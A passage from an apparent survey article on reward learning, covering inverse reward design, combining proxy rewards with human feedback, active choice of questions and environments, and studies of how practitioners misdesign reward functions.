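The software now infers that she wants pasta, because each source gave almost no probability to the option the other rated most likely. This conclusion would be correct if both models were accurate, but it is much more likely that one of them is wrong. The robot should then become less certain instead of settling on pasta.

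Adding the two reward functions doesn't solve the problem either. If a messy cake-and-toast dish counts as 0.8 of each, the sum gives it 1.6, compared with 1 for a proper cake or a proper toast. The robot therefore makes the messy dish, which it wouldn't have made under either reward function alone.

#### Mixing behaviours instead of weights

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose *multitask inverse reward design* (MIRD), which looks for reward functions whose behaviour lies between the behaviours of the two inputs. To draw one sample, the software does the following:

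1. It picks a random proportion b between 0 and 1.
2. It simulates a set of trajectories, a proportion b of them from a robot that follows the first reward function and the rest from one that follows the second.
3. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward function that explains the whole set.

Repeating this gives a distribution over reward functions. If the two inputs lead to the same average value of some feature, every sampled reward function does too. For example, if both would leave the kitchen clean, so will every sample.

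The method also guarantees that if the robot follows any one of the sampled reward functions, its expected true reward is at least as high as it would have been under the worse of the two inputs. Suppose following the "toast" reward would be worth 10 to Alice and following the "cake" reward 4. A sample that leads to toast 70% of the time and cake otherwise is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, and no sample is worth less than 4. The guarantee is modest, since choosing one of the inputs at random would also satisfy it, and it doesn't help if both inputs are bad.

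A variant called MIRD-IF allows for errors in individual weights. It assumes that either input may have the correct value for each weight, and it simulates robots that follow every combination. This makes it more likely that the true reward is among the possibilities, but the number of combinations doubles with each weight on which the inputs disagree, reaching over a million with 20 such weights.

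The researchers compared the two versions in a small simulated kitchen. The robot could turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast. One input reward gave cake 3 points and toast none, the other did the reverse, and both gave pasta 1 point. The robot's planner avoided actions that would stop it from pursuing other plausible rewards later. With MIRD, the robot made dough, which kept both cake and toast possible. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour alone to keep pasta possible too, because one combination of the two inputs' weights gives cake and toast 0 points and pasta 1.

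Either MIRD or MIRD-IF could be the right choice. MIRD assumes that what the inputs agree on is correct, so the robot gets more done. MIRD-IF protects against the possibility that both inputs are partly wrong, so the robot may do nothing for a long time. MIRD-IF's caution has little downside if someone is available to answer a question.

In another test, one input rewarded toast much more strongly than the other rewarded cake. Both versions were better than the simpler methods at keeping the stronger reward from dominating, because they mix behaviours, which don't depend on the size of the reward values. But the robot sometimes did nothing, because the inverse reinforcement learning step had given dough a negative reward.

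These were toy experiments with five runs per condition and no human participants. Every sample requires its own round of inverse reinforcement learning, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn could take too much computation in realistic environments. They also left for future work whether the resulting distribution helps a robot choose good questions.

### Correcting a written reward during training

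A system can also combine a proxy with feedback without working out a distribution over true rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the written reward function and adds a learned correction to it. People compare pairs of trajectories, and the software uses their answers to learn which transitions between states the proxy scores wrongly. A few corrections may be enough if the proxy is mostly right. On reward-hacking benchmarks, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch.

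Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, correct the agent's actions instead. Their method, ICoPro, trains a network that estimates the long-term value of each action in each state, and repeats three phases:

1. The agent acts, and a labeller watches short segments. In each segment she can name a better action for one of the states, or approve the whole segment.
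2. The network learns from all the corrections so far. It adjusts its estimates until the labeller's action has the highest value in 98% of the corrected states.
3. The agent trains on the proxy reward, while an additional penalty keeps it from forgetting the corrections.

The penalty applies unless the network values the labeller's action at least 0.05 higher than every other action. If she chose "left", and the network values left at 1.00 and right at 1.02, the penalty is 1.02 + 0.05 − 1.00 = 0.07. In states without a correction, the agent uses an earlier version of its network to pick the best action, then treats that action as if a labeller had chosen it. This reduces the number of labels it needs and makes training more stable.

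With simulated labellers, the combination usually did better than either source alone. Some of the Atari scores were:

| Game | Proxy reward only | Corrections only (better of two methods) | ICoPro | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 2 | 25 | 62 | 66 |
| Seaquest | 707 | 790 | 1,275 | 1,072 |
| Hero | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 | 26,866 |
| Alien | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 2,909 |

However, these Atari scores mainly show that a more experienced agent can speed up learning, and they don't show that corrections can repair a bad reward function. The simulated labellers were agents trained on the same proxy reward, often for much longer. In Boxing, the labeller had trained for 10 million steps and the ICoPro agent for 500,000.

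The motorway simulations are a better test, because the labeller had trained on a different reward from the ones the agent received. Some of the agent's proxies left out lane changes, and one only penalised crashes. ICoPro quickly matched the labeller's driving with every proxy, while training on the proxy alone gave unstable results. ICoPro also worked well when up to a quarter of the corrections were random.

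In a small test with real people, 500 corrections per task were enough for ICoPro to teach an agent to play Pong and to drive fast on the motorway. An agent that only imitated the corrections lost at Pong, with an average score of −11.26, while the ICoPro agent averaged 7.83. On the motorway, the imitating agent crashed in 41% of episodes, compared with 22% for the ICoPro agent. The researchers gave people written instructions to drive as fast as possible, overtake and avoid crashes, so they were applying a goal they had been given, as in the slider studies.

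Jiang and colleagues expect the two sources to complement each other because the sources are probably wrong in different states. This seems reasonable for a crash penalty and a driver who sometimes misjudges a gap, but Jiang and colleagues have no theory yet of when it holds. A labeller who also wrote the proxy may overlook the same things both times, and ICoPro cannot detect this. ICoPro also learns the values of actions without inferring what the person wants, so it doesn't become more cautious in situations that neither source covered.

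## Choosing which reward functions and environments to ask about

The designers in Ratner's studies wrote reward functions for whatever maps the researchers gave them. Software can instead choose the questions, so that each answer is as informative as possible. *Active Inverse Reward Design*, by Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, breaks reward design into a series of small questions. For each question, the designer picks the best of a few reward functions or sets a few weights. The software then updates its probabilities with inverse reward design (IRD).

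### What a choice between two poor rewards reveals

Their example is a program that buys plane tickets. Alice wants cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye, which is a flight with an overnight leg. Suppose the training environment offers three flights:

| Flight | Stops | Red-eye | Value to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | yes | −6 − 5 − 3 = −14 |
| $7 | 0 | yes | −7 − 3 = −10 |
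| $8 | 1 | no | −8 − 5 = −13 |

Alice first writes a weight of −1 per dollar, and the program picks the $6 flight. She would rather fly nonstop, so she adds a weight of −5 per stop. The program now picks the $7 flight, which is the best one, and she considers the reward function finished. Later the program has to choose between a $5 red-eye and a $7 daytime flight, both nonstop. It buys the red-eye, which is worth −8 to her, instead of the daytime flight, which is worth −7.

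IRD would not assume that the missing red-eye penalty is zero, but it couldn't infer the right value either. The $7 flight is the best one in training whether Alice would pay $3 to avoid a red-eye or nothing at all, so her finished reward function is consistent with both.

The software therefore offers her two reward functions that ignore stops. One penalises only the price and leads to buying the $6 flight. The other also has a red-eye weight of −3 and leads to buying the $8 flight. Both are worse than the reward function she already wrote, but she prefers the second because its flight is worth −13 to her and the other is worth −14. Both flights have one stop, so stops can't explain her choice. If she made no mistake, avoiding a red-eye is worth more than $2 to her.

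Small questions can also reveal more in total. If the software asks a designer who never errs which of ten proxies is best, she can give only ten different answers. If it asks her about pairs, it can learn her full ranking, of which there are 3.6 million possibilities. In practice there are fewer, because some proxies lead to the same behaviour.

### Expected information gain

To choose a question, the software needs to estimate how much it will learn before it hears the answer. It measures uncertainty by *entropy*:

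H = −sum of p × log₂ p

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The *expected information gain* of a question is

H(answer) − average over possible true rewards r of H(answer, if r is the true reward)

The first term is how unsure the software is about what Alice will say. The second is how unsure it would still be if it knew exactly what she wanted, because she sometimes makes mistakes or has no preference. The difference between the two is how much the software can expect to learn about the true reward from her answer.

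Suppose the software knows the weights for price and stops, and considers red-eye weights of 0 and −3 equally likely. With β = 1, three possible questions compare as follows:

| Flights the two reward functions would buy | Chance she picks the second, if red-eyes count 0 | Same, if they count −3 | First term | Second term | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 and $8 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
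| $7 and $7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| $6 and $7 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |

The first question is worth asking because either answer changes the probability that Alice minds red-eyes. It rises from 0.5 to 0.86 if she picks the $8 flight and falls to 0.23 if she picks the $6 flight. The last question is useless because the software can already predict her answer.

The middle question shows why the second term matters. Its two reward functions both have the correct weight for stops, but one has a red-eye weight of 0 and the other has −3. Both lead to buying the $7 flight, so the model predicts that Alice will choose between them at random. A rule that used only the first term would rank this question highest. Volume removal, the rule that Basu and colleagues used for comparisons, has the same flaw.

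But a real Alice might easily answer the middle question by reading the two red-eye weights and picking −3. IRD would not use those numbers, just as it did not use the lava weight she wrote on purpose.

Information about the reward isn't always useful for acting. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use information gain to choose where an expert's demonstration should start. They point out that a learner trying to identify the reward may ask about states it already knows to avoid. For example, learning whether lava is worth −10 or −100 provides up to one bit, but doesn't help a robot that would go round the lava in either case. They recommend maximizing information about the reward when the reward function is itself the goal, and otherwise prefer a criterion that targets how well the learner will act.

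Lazzati and Metelli, in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), replace the average with the worst case. Their software would compare requests for feedback by the least helpful answer each could get, and choose the one where that answer reduces the remaining error most. This avoids predicting how likely each answer is, but it could pass over a question that would very probably settle the matter.

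The criterion also works for ordinary conversation. *CLAIM* (2026) uses it to pick a clarifying question for a language model to ask. Several models answer the user's query, and the software groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. It then simulates the user's reply to each candidate question, has the models answer again, and picks the question that lowers the entropy most. This measures agreement among the models, so a question could score well by making them all agree on something the user didn't want.

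### Choosing from a small set of reward functions

The simpler of the two question types in *Active Inverse Reward Design* asks Alice to choose from a short list. The software builds the list as follows:

1. Before the first question, it draws a pool of reward functions at random (100 in the main tests) and works out how the robot would behave in training under each.
2. It starts the list with one reward function from the pool.
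3. It tries adding each of the others in turn, computes the information gain of the resulting list, and keeps the best addition.
4. It repeats the third step until the list is long enough, shows Alice the list, and updates its probabilities after her answer.

This is a *greedy* search, because it never reconsiders an earlier addition. A pool of 100 contains about 75 million different lists of five, and the greedy search evaluates only a few hundred. In the flight example, if the list starts with a reward function that leads to buying the $6 flight, adding one that leads to buying the $7 flight gains no information. Adding one that leads to buying the $8 flight gains 0.30 bits, so the software adds that one.

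The short list also makes it easy to compute the constant Z(w), which is the main computational obstacle in IRD. Alice could only have chosen one of the five reward functions on the list, and the software has already planned for each of them. Limiting the pool to 100 reward functions loses little, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour.

### Setting a few weights

A designer can find it hard to compare the reward functions in a list. If one makes a car tailgate and another makes it block the fast lane, she may not know which is worse. In a weight-setting question, she instead adjusts one to three weights while the software holds the others fixed. Mindermann and colleagues imagine an interface with sliders that shows how each change affects the robot's behaviour.

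The values of the fixed weights matter a great deal. Suppose the software asks Alice for the red-eye weight and fixes price at −1 per dollar:

| Fixed weight for stops | Red-eye weight she sets | Flight the program buys |
|---|---|---|
| −5 (correct) | Between 0 and −6 | $7 |
| −5 (correct) | Below −6 | $8 |
| 0 (wrong) | Between 0 and −2 | $6 |
| 0 (wrong) | Below −2 | $8 |

With the correct weight for stops, she gets her favourite flight at any slider setting between 0 and −6, so the software can't tell from her answer whether the weight is 0 or −3. With the wrong weight for stops, she has to choose between the $6 and the $8 flight, and a setting below −2 shows that she minds red-eyes. The software learns the same thing from −3 as from −8, because both settings select the $8 flight.

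This is also why the software shows her a set of values for the other weights when it asks for the trade-off. She can answer by looking at behaviour, without having to know her true weights or worry about how the number she sets would work elsewhere. Swing weighting, by contrast, requires the number itself to be right.

The software chooses the adjustable features one at a time, each time picking the one that gives the most information gain. For each candidate feature, it also tunes the fixed weights by gradient descent, repeatedly changing them slightly in the direction that raises the information gain. Gradient descent can get stuck at a mediocre question, so it starts from the best of 20 random settings. To keep the calculation manageable, the software considers only nine values for a single adjustable weight, five values each for two weights, and three each for three, so a question covers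 at most 27 reward functions. Alice can still use a finer slider. Choosing a question took a few seconds on one graphics processor.

### Results with simulated designers

Mindermann and colleagues tested both kinds of question in two settings. One offered 100 flights with 20 features each. In the other, a robot moved around a 10-by-10 grid containing 20 objects, some "hot" and worth approaching and some "cold" and worth avoiding. The software usually considered a million possible true rewards. It asked 20 questions about a single training environment, and after each one the researchers measured the regret from planning with the average of its posterior in 100 new environments.

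The first test compared randomly chosen lists of different lengths with full IRD, in which the designer picks from every available proxy. Each method got 20 answers. Full IRD did better on the first question, but short lists had lower regret after about five questions. This fits the flight example. A long list quickly reveals the best behaviour in training, but asking for the best again adds little.

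Choosing the lists by information gain improved the results further, especially in later rounds, when a random question was unlikely to address the remaining uncertainty. The greedy search did as well as picking the best of 10,000 random lists. For weight-setting questions, choosing both the feature and the fixed weights carefully gave the best results. Choosing only the feature and leaving all the fixed weights at zero still worked well and saved most of the computation.

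Longer lists reduced regret faster when the software chose them actively, but this result assumes that people judge long lists as accurately as short ones. Questions about a single weight were also effective and are probably easier to answer.

In the most ambitious test, the true reward was quadratic, meaning it included products of pairs of features. For example, Alice might tolerate a layover or a red-eye but hate the two together. The software asked only about linear reward functions, which can't express this. Her choices between flights can still reveal it, because the software infers the true reward from the behavior each option produces. With weight-setting questions, the software reached low regret. When it wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, its estimate had low entropy but led to high regret, so low entropy doesn't prove that the software has learned the true reward.

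A simulated designer, not a person, answered all of these questions. It followed the IRD formula with β = 0.5, and the software assumed the same formula and β. The simulated designer also rarely made mistakes. Weights ranged from −9 to 9, so two flights typically differed by dozens of units of reward, and by a rough calculation it would pick the better of two random flights about 97% of the time. The researchers note that β may need tuning for real applications, since too low a value wastes information and too high a value can make the software overconfident.

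### Proposing new environments

Neither kind of question can reveal the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. If none of the training flights is a red-eye, changing the red-eye weight never changes which flight the program buys, so asking about that weight has zero gain. The same is true of lava when the training map has only dirt and grass. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest choosing the environment as well as the question.

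He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, do this for the usual cycle of writing, testing and revising a reward function. Their software looks for the failures in advance. After each reward function, it proposes a new environment M and asks the designer for a reward function that works there. It chooses the environment with the largest value of

f(M) = H(w | answers so far) − E[H(w | answers so far and a reward function written for M)]

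where w stands for the true weights. This is expected information gain again, calculated from the other side. In the flight example, the entropy of the red-eye weight is 1 bit before the question about the $6 and $8 flights and 0.70 bits on average afterwards, which gives the same gain of 0.30.

Suppose Alice's robot has learned the grass weight but still assigns equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10, an entropy of 1.58 bits. Another map without lava would provide no further information. A map with a 3-step route over one cell of lava and a 6-step detour would provide 0.86 bits with β = 1, because if Alice dislikes lava, she would write a weight that leads to the detour. If she writes one that leads over the lava, that doesn't show whether the weight she wants is 0 or +10. The software could then propose a map where the lava route is longer, since only someone who likes lava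 would want the robot to take it.

The designer can work in independent or joint mode, as in Ratner's studies. In joint mode, the update treats each revision as new evidence about every environment so far, so the first environment counts four times after four revisions, even if the designer overlooks the same thing there each time.

Computing f(M) exactly is impractical, so the software represents its posterior by 500 sampled reward functions, considers 64 random environments, and looks only one question ahead. It also assumes that a designer who wanted a sampled reward function would write exactly that function. It still has to plan for 32,000 combinations of reward function and environment, which took four minutes per proposal on a cloud computer.

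### Simulated drivers

He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward function had six features, including speed, control effort and closeness to other cars. The software could propose any of 274,000 starting arrangements of the cars and cones. The researchers then measured regret on 500 arrangements sampled from a different set, in which the other cars tended to start closer.

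The experiment compared three ways of choosing the next environment: by information gain, at random, and by difficulty, which was higher when other cars and cones were closer. In both modes, choosing by information gain led to significantly lower regret than either alternative over nine rounds from six random starting environments. Planning with the average of the posterior also beat following the designer's latest reward function literally.

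Some of the most useful environments looked easy. On one nearly empty road, the current reward function led the car to crash into one of the two other vehicles. The software chose environments where the plausible reward functions disagreed about what to do, rather than searching for crashes, but the current best guess is quite likely to be wrong in such environments. In contrast, the difficulty rule kept proposing similar crowded scenes that the designer had already dealt with.

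These simulations were less favourable to the software than those of Mindermann and colleagues in one respect. The simulated designer had a β of 0.1 divided by the number of environments, while the software assumed a β of 1. It therefore overestimated her reliability at least tenfold and still beat the other two rules. But her mistakes were random, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would perform with a designer who overlooks the same thing in every environment.

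### The study with robotics experts

For an early workshop version, He and Dragan (2020) answered the software's questions themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. For the 2021 paper, they recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts had ten minutes to get used to the features, then designed reward functions for the driving they personally preferred. This task was closer to real reward design than Ratner's studies, which showed people the trajectory they had to produce.

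The experts went through four-round sequences with three methods and three random seeds. The paper gives the total as 36 reward designs (4 × 3 × 3). This is almost certainly the number per expert, because 36 designs overall would make only nine sequences, too few for each of the 14 experts to complete one. If every expert completed all 36, the study collected 504 designs.

The experts' true rewards were unknown, so He and Dragan could not measure regret. Instead, they counted violations of seven kinds, including collisions, speeding, harsh control and leaving the road. Choosing environments by information gain led to the fewest violations on average. The experts also watched and rated the behaviour that their latest reward function produced in each proposed environment. Their ratings were worse in the environments chosen by information gain than in those chosen by difficulty, which suggests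 that the software was finding real weaknesses in the reward functions.

Developers often search directly for situations that cause violations. He and Dragan argue that this misses subtler failures, such as tailgating or barely avoiding a collision, and some of the environments rated highest as edge cases involved no violation. But the same argument weakens their main measure, violation counts, because an expert who was happy to brake hard would get a worse score for a reward function that matched her wishes. The ratings support the claim that the software finds failures better than the violation counts support the claim that it learned what each expert wanted.

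Proposing environments doesn't fully solve the problem of absent features, because the software can propose an environment with lava only if somebody has put lava in the simulator. He and Dragan say that their method works best when the simulator can produce everything the robot will later meet. The software can't detect a missing feature itself, but a designer who notices one can add it partway through, and the software then recomputes its posterior from all her earlier reward functions.

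### One question in many environments

Environments that the robot encounters in use can include things the simulator lacks. Liampas asks the designer about these environments in batches. In each round, the software chooses one list of five reward functions for the whole batch, and the designer picks the best function for each environment.

In simulation, variety saved a lot of answers:

| Method | Answers until the software found the true reward |
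|---|---|
| One training environment | Never exactly, though close to optimal behaviour after about 50 |
| Batches of 5 environments, 5 questions per batch | 30 |
| Batches of 5 environments, 1 question per batch | 15 |
| Batches of 10 environments, 3 questions per batch | 10 |

The last row required only one question, but the designer had to answer it ten times. When Liampas tried asking for a single answer that covered the whole batch, the probabilities did not settle on any reward function. This matches Ratner's finding that people do better with one environment at a time, although no people took part in this experiment.

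Liampas also tested whether the software could learn about features that appeared only in later batches. There were six batches of ten answers, each with new features. The robot reached optimal performance after about 40 answers, before the software had seen any evidence about the features in the last two batches. This was probably because the software was choosing from a finite list of possible true rewards. Once the weights it had learned matched only one reward on the list, that reward also gave it the weights for features it hadn't seen. Real preferences don't come from such a list, so the result probably overstates how quickly a robot could learn about new features.

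### Guarantees for choosing environments

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies the same choice for demonstrations. Its software chooses the environment in which an expert should demonstrate a task, to learn a reward function that also works in other environments. It first goes through the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate, then chooses the one that offers the most information compared with what it already has.

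In a simplified version with two features, suppose the software has 20 units of information about grass and 1 about lava. One environment would add 5 units about grass, and another would add 1 about grass and 2 about lava. The largest relative increase is 5/20 = 0.25 in the first and 2/1 = 2 in the second, so the software chooses the second, even though it adds fewer units in total.

Villin and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret in any environment. The limit has two parts. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, and after the initial phase it doesn't depend on how many environments are available. The second depends on how much the new environment relies on aspects of the reward that none of the available ones can reveal. This part reflects the problem of the absent feature, and only a wider range of environments can reduce it, however many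 demonstrations there are.

They simulated an expert in sets of 100 random mazes. Without the initial phase, their rule needed 20 demonstrations to reach the regret that taking turns reached with 100. With the initial phase, it caught up after about 60, so the phase that the proof requires seems longer than necessary in practice. The advantage depends on the environments revealing different things about the reward. In another experiment, they all revealed the same things, and choosing among them made no difference.

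The rule often picked mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. In an open maze with blocked goals, the simulated expert wanders at random, which shows that all the cells within reach are worth the same to it. That inference only works if the person behaves as the model predicts. Someone stuck in an impossible maze might instead stop, or head for the wall nearest the goal.

The proofs cover demonstrations but not written reward functions. The selection rule might also work for written reward functions under the IRD approximation that treats them as demonstrations, but it would then be subject to that approximation's errors.

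## How people write reward functions and what a wrong model of them costs

Inverse reward design (IRD) assumes that a designer picks a proxy reward that works nearly as well as possible in the training environment, and that any mistakes she makes are random. Most simulated designers fit this assumption because researchers programmed them that way. Studies of practitioners show that they fit it less closely.

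### Reward functions for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They examined ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. Eight groups explained how they had arrived at their reward function. All eight had used trial and error, writing a linear function and then changing the weights or features until the car learned to drive acceptably.

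Knox and colleagues then worked out how the reward functions score two simple trajectories. In one the car stays parked, and in the other it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could do this for nine of the ten functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score.

The other two failed a stricter test. A reward function implies a crash rate at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked. If p is the probability that a trip succeeds, this rate is where

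reward(parked) = p × reward(success) + (1 − p) × reward(crash)

Suppose a successful trip scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Then p is 5/6, so driving scores at least as high as staying parked if there are at least five safe trips for every crash. With trips of 10 km, that allows one crash every 55 km, counting the half trip that ends in the crash. Even the strictest of the nine published functions allowed a crash rate 2,000 times that of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where crashes matter less.

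The researchers surely didn't want cars like this. Knox and colleagues mention that a heavy crash penalty can teach a car that still drives badly not to move at all, which is one reason to keep the penalty low. A designer who tunes the penalty by watching the car learn may therefore choose a number that reflects the weakness of the learning algorithm. IRD handles part of this well because it ignores the size of the penalty and uses only the resulting driving, but it needs an accurate model of the learner that did the driving.

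In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward function also encouraged a particular way of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Such hints, called *reward shaping*, can speed up learning, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. All ten reward functions left out at least one of eight things that Knox and colleagues think matter, such as obeying the law or the passengers' experience, though they call this judgement highly subjective.

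### Thirty experts and a hungry animal

Nobody knows the true reward for driving, so it is hard to say how wrong these functions are. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched people write reward functions for a task with a known goal. They adapted a grid from Singh and colleagues, in which a simulated animal can't eat while it is thirsty. In their version, the animal becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 at each step, and the goal is to keep it fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. The reward function has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

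All 30 participants had researched or used reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth, and 17 were PhD students. They had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best results. The food and water could be in different corners each time a participant trained an agent, and the reward function was supposed to work for every placement.

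When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 submitted reward functions (83%) led a near-perfect planner to do the right thing, but only 14 (47%) did when they were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues take this as support for IRD, since a reward function that works in some places and fails in others is better treated as evidence than as a definition. That seems right, but IRD also requires knowing which placements the designer had actually dealt with. If the software counts all of them as the training environment, more than half of these experts violate its main assumption.

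#### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 who had tried several and whose final choice worked in the easiest placement. Fifteen of them (68%) had discarded a function that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard learning algorithms. With the DDQN algorithm, one person's discarded function kept the animal fed for 138,092 steps over 5,000 training episodes, compared with 1,031 for the final choice. This criterion for overfitting is lenient, because a final choice counts as overfitted even if the better result came from an algorithm the participant never used.

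In computer experiments, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and changed only the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates. Their rankings of the functions under different settings had correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With one function, agents averaged about 94,000 fed steps at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 12,600 at 0.99. Software that assumes a perfect planner may therefore interpret a proxy using behaviour that the designer never saw.

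#### Scoring states one at a time

The mistake that recurred most was to ask how good it is to be in each state, without working out how the rewards add up. Most participants (83%) did this at some point. One of them, P25, reasoned that being fed and not thirsty is best, that avoiding thirst is better than avoiding hunger, and that being both hungry and thirsty is worst:

| State | P25's reward |
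|---|---|
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Fed, thirsty | −0.35 |
| Hungry, thirsty | −1 |

The best policy under this reward function is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the function looks sensible. Suppose the food is 9 steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller of the two grids that Booth and colleagues used. The animal eats for 10 steps on average before it gets thirsty, then walks 9 steps to the water and 9 steps back. If we ignore any thirst on the way back or at the water, the round trip earns 10 − 9 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, while staying at the water earns 0.3 per step.

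Regan and Boutilier had warned that people could similarly confuse a state's reward with what the state leads to. Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate. One who did, P23, said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the animal at the water. Yet the function that Booth and colleagues report for P23 gives that state a reward of 0.5, and the animal does stay at the water when food and water are in opposite corners.

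None of this complexity was necessary, because every available algorithm could learn from a reward of 1 for each step on which the agent was fed and 0 otherwise. Yet 97% of the participants added something to this reward.

### Checking a reward function against a person's ranking

P25 would probably have noticed the problem after comparing two trajectories, one with a fed animal and one with an animal that only drinks. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this kind of check into a number. A person ranks some trajectories, and the software ranks them by total reward. If there are no ties, the *trajectory alignment coefficient* is

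(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The coefficient is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. The driving scores of 10, 0 and −50 used above come from an example in this paper. The example adds a fourth option, a trip with a 10% chance of a crash, which has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function ranks this gamble above staying parked, but most people would not. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

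The coefficient counts every pair equally. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, so a single reversed pair still leaves it at 0.97, even if that pair is the one that involves crashing. It also can't detect a problem with lava if no ranked trajectory crosses any.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who chose the better of two reward functions for the hungry-thirsty task. Each person made four choices with only an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, four with the coefficient added, and four with both the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings added. With only the expert's ranking, they picked the function that led to better learning 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. They chose correctly 93% of the time with the coefficient and 95% with the chart as well. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own score, so it contained no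 human errors. The study shows that practitioners can use an accurate ranking, which is easier than producing one.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, set a harder task. Eleven practitioners tuned eight weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. Every participant could see the total reward their current weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. Nobody could train an agent while tuning, because training would have taken too long.

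Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% in the group without it. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.042, apparently from a one-sided test). The second group's standard error was 20 percentage points. With five practitioners, that is possible only if one practitioner's weights worked nearly every time and the other four's almost never did. Those four failed after adjusting their weights about 50 times on average, even though they could see which clips their weights scored in the wrong order.

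The researchers also trained a reward function directly on the 148 comparisons, using a smooth version of the coefficient. It led to successful landings 70% of the time, about as good as the people who had the coefficient, while the game's default reward function reached 100%. The researchers prove that, in the limit where the smooth version matches the coefficient, wrong answers don't change the best solution as long as every pair is more likely to get the right answer than the wrong one. A systematic mistake breaks this condition by making the wrong answer more likely for some pairs.

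### What people miss when they watch

IRD assumes that the designer can judge the behaviour her proxy produces. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. The study is mainly about language models that write reward functions, but two of its researchers also watched videos of the trained robots and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark's score for simple manipulation (0.78), but poorly for care tasks (0.36) and humanoid robots (0.26).

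In one care task, a robot scratched a patient's itch and scored well, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see on video, so a designer who tests by watching could make the same mistake in every training environment and approve this robot each time.

Watching the robot revealed other problems. Nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Two simple scripts, one that made the robot hop backwards and one that made it rock in place, earned about as much. The correlations are rough because there were only two raters, who were also authors, but most people would agree that rocking in place isn't walking.

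### A systematic mistake read as noise

P25's mistake shows what can go wrong when software uses the IRD formula. Suppose a designer wants the animal fed and writes P25's four numbers. The software assumes that she wrote them for a grid with the food and water 9 steps apart, and considers two possible true rewards. One gives a point for every step on which the animal is fed, and the other for every step on which it is not thirsty. They start out equally likely. Half of the proxies she could have written keep the animal at the water, and the other half make it go back and forth:

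| Behaviour over 28 steps | Fed steps | Steps without thirst |
|---|---|---|
| Back and forth | 10 | 19 |
| Staying at the water | 0 | 28 |

Her proxy keeps the animal at the water. With β = 0.3, the probability that she would write such a proxy is:

- if she wants the animal fed: 1 / (1 + e³) = 0.047
- if she wants it not thirsty: 1 / (1 + e^−2.7) = 0.937

The software now assigns a 95% probability to her caring about thirst and not about food. If she makes the same mistake in two more environments of this kind, the software treats the three proxies as independent evidence, and the probability rises to nearly 100%.

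| Model of the designer | Probability of "not thirsty" after one proxy | After three |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes, β = 0.3 | 95% | 99.99% |
| Random mistakes, β = 0.1 | 73% | 95% |
| As in the first row, but half of those who want the animal fed make P25's mistake every time | 64% | 62% |

Lowering β only delays the false conclusion. The third model avoids it because, under that model, a person who makes a habitual mistake once is almost as likely to make it three times.

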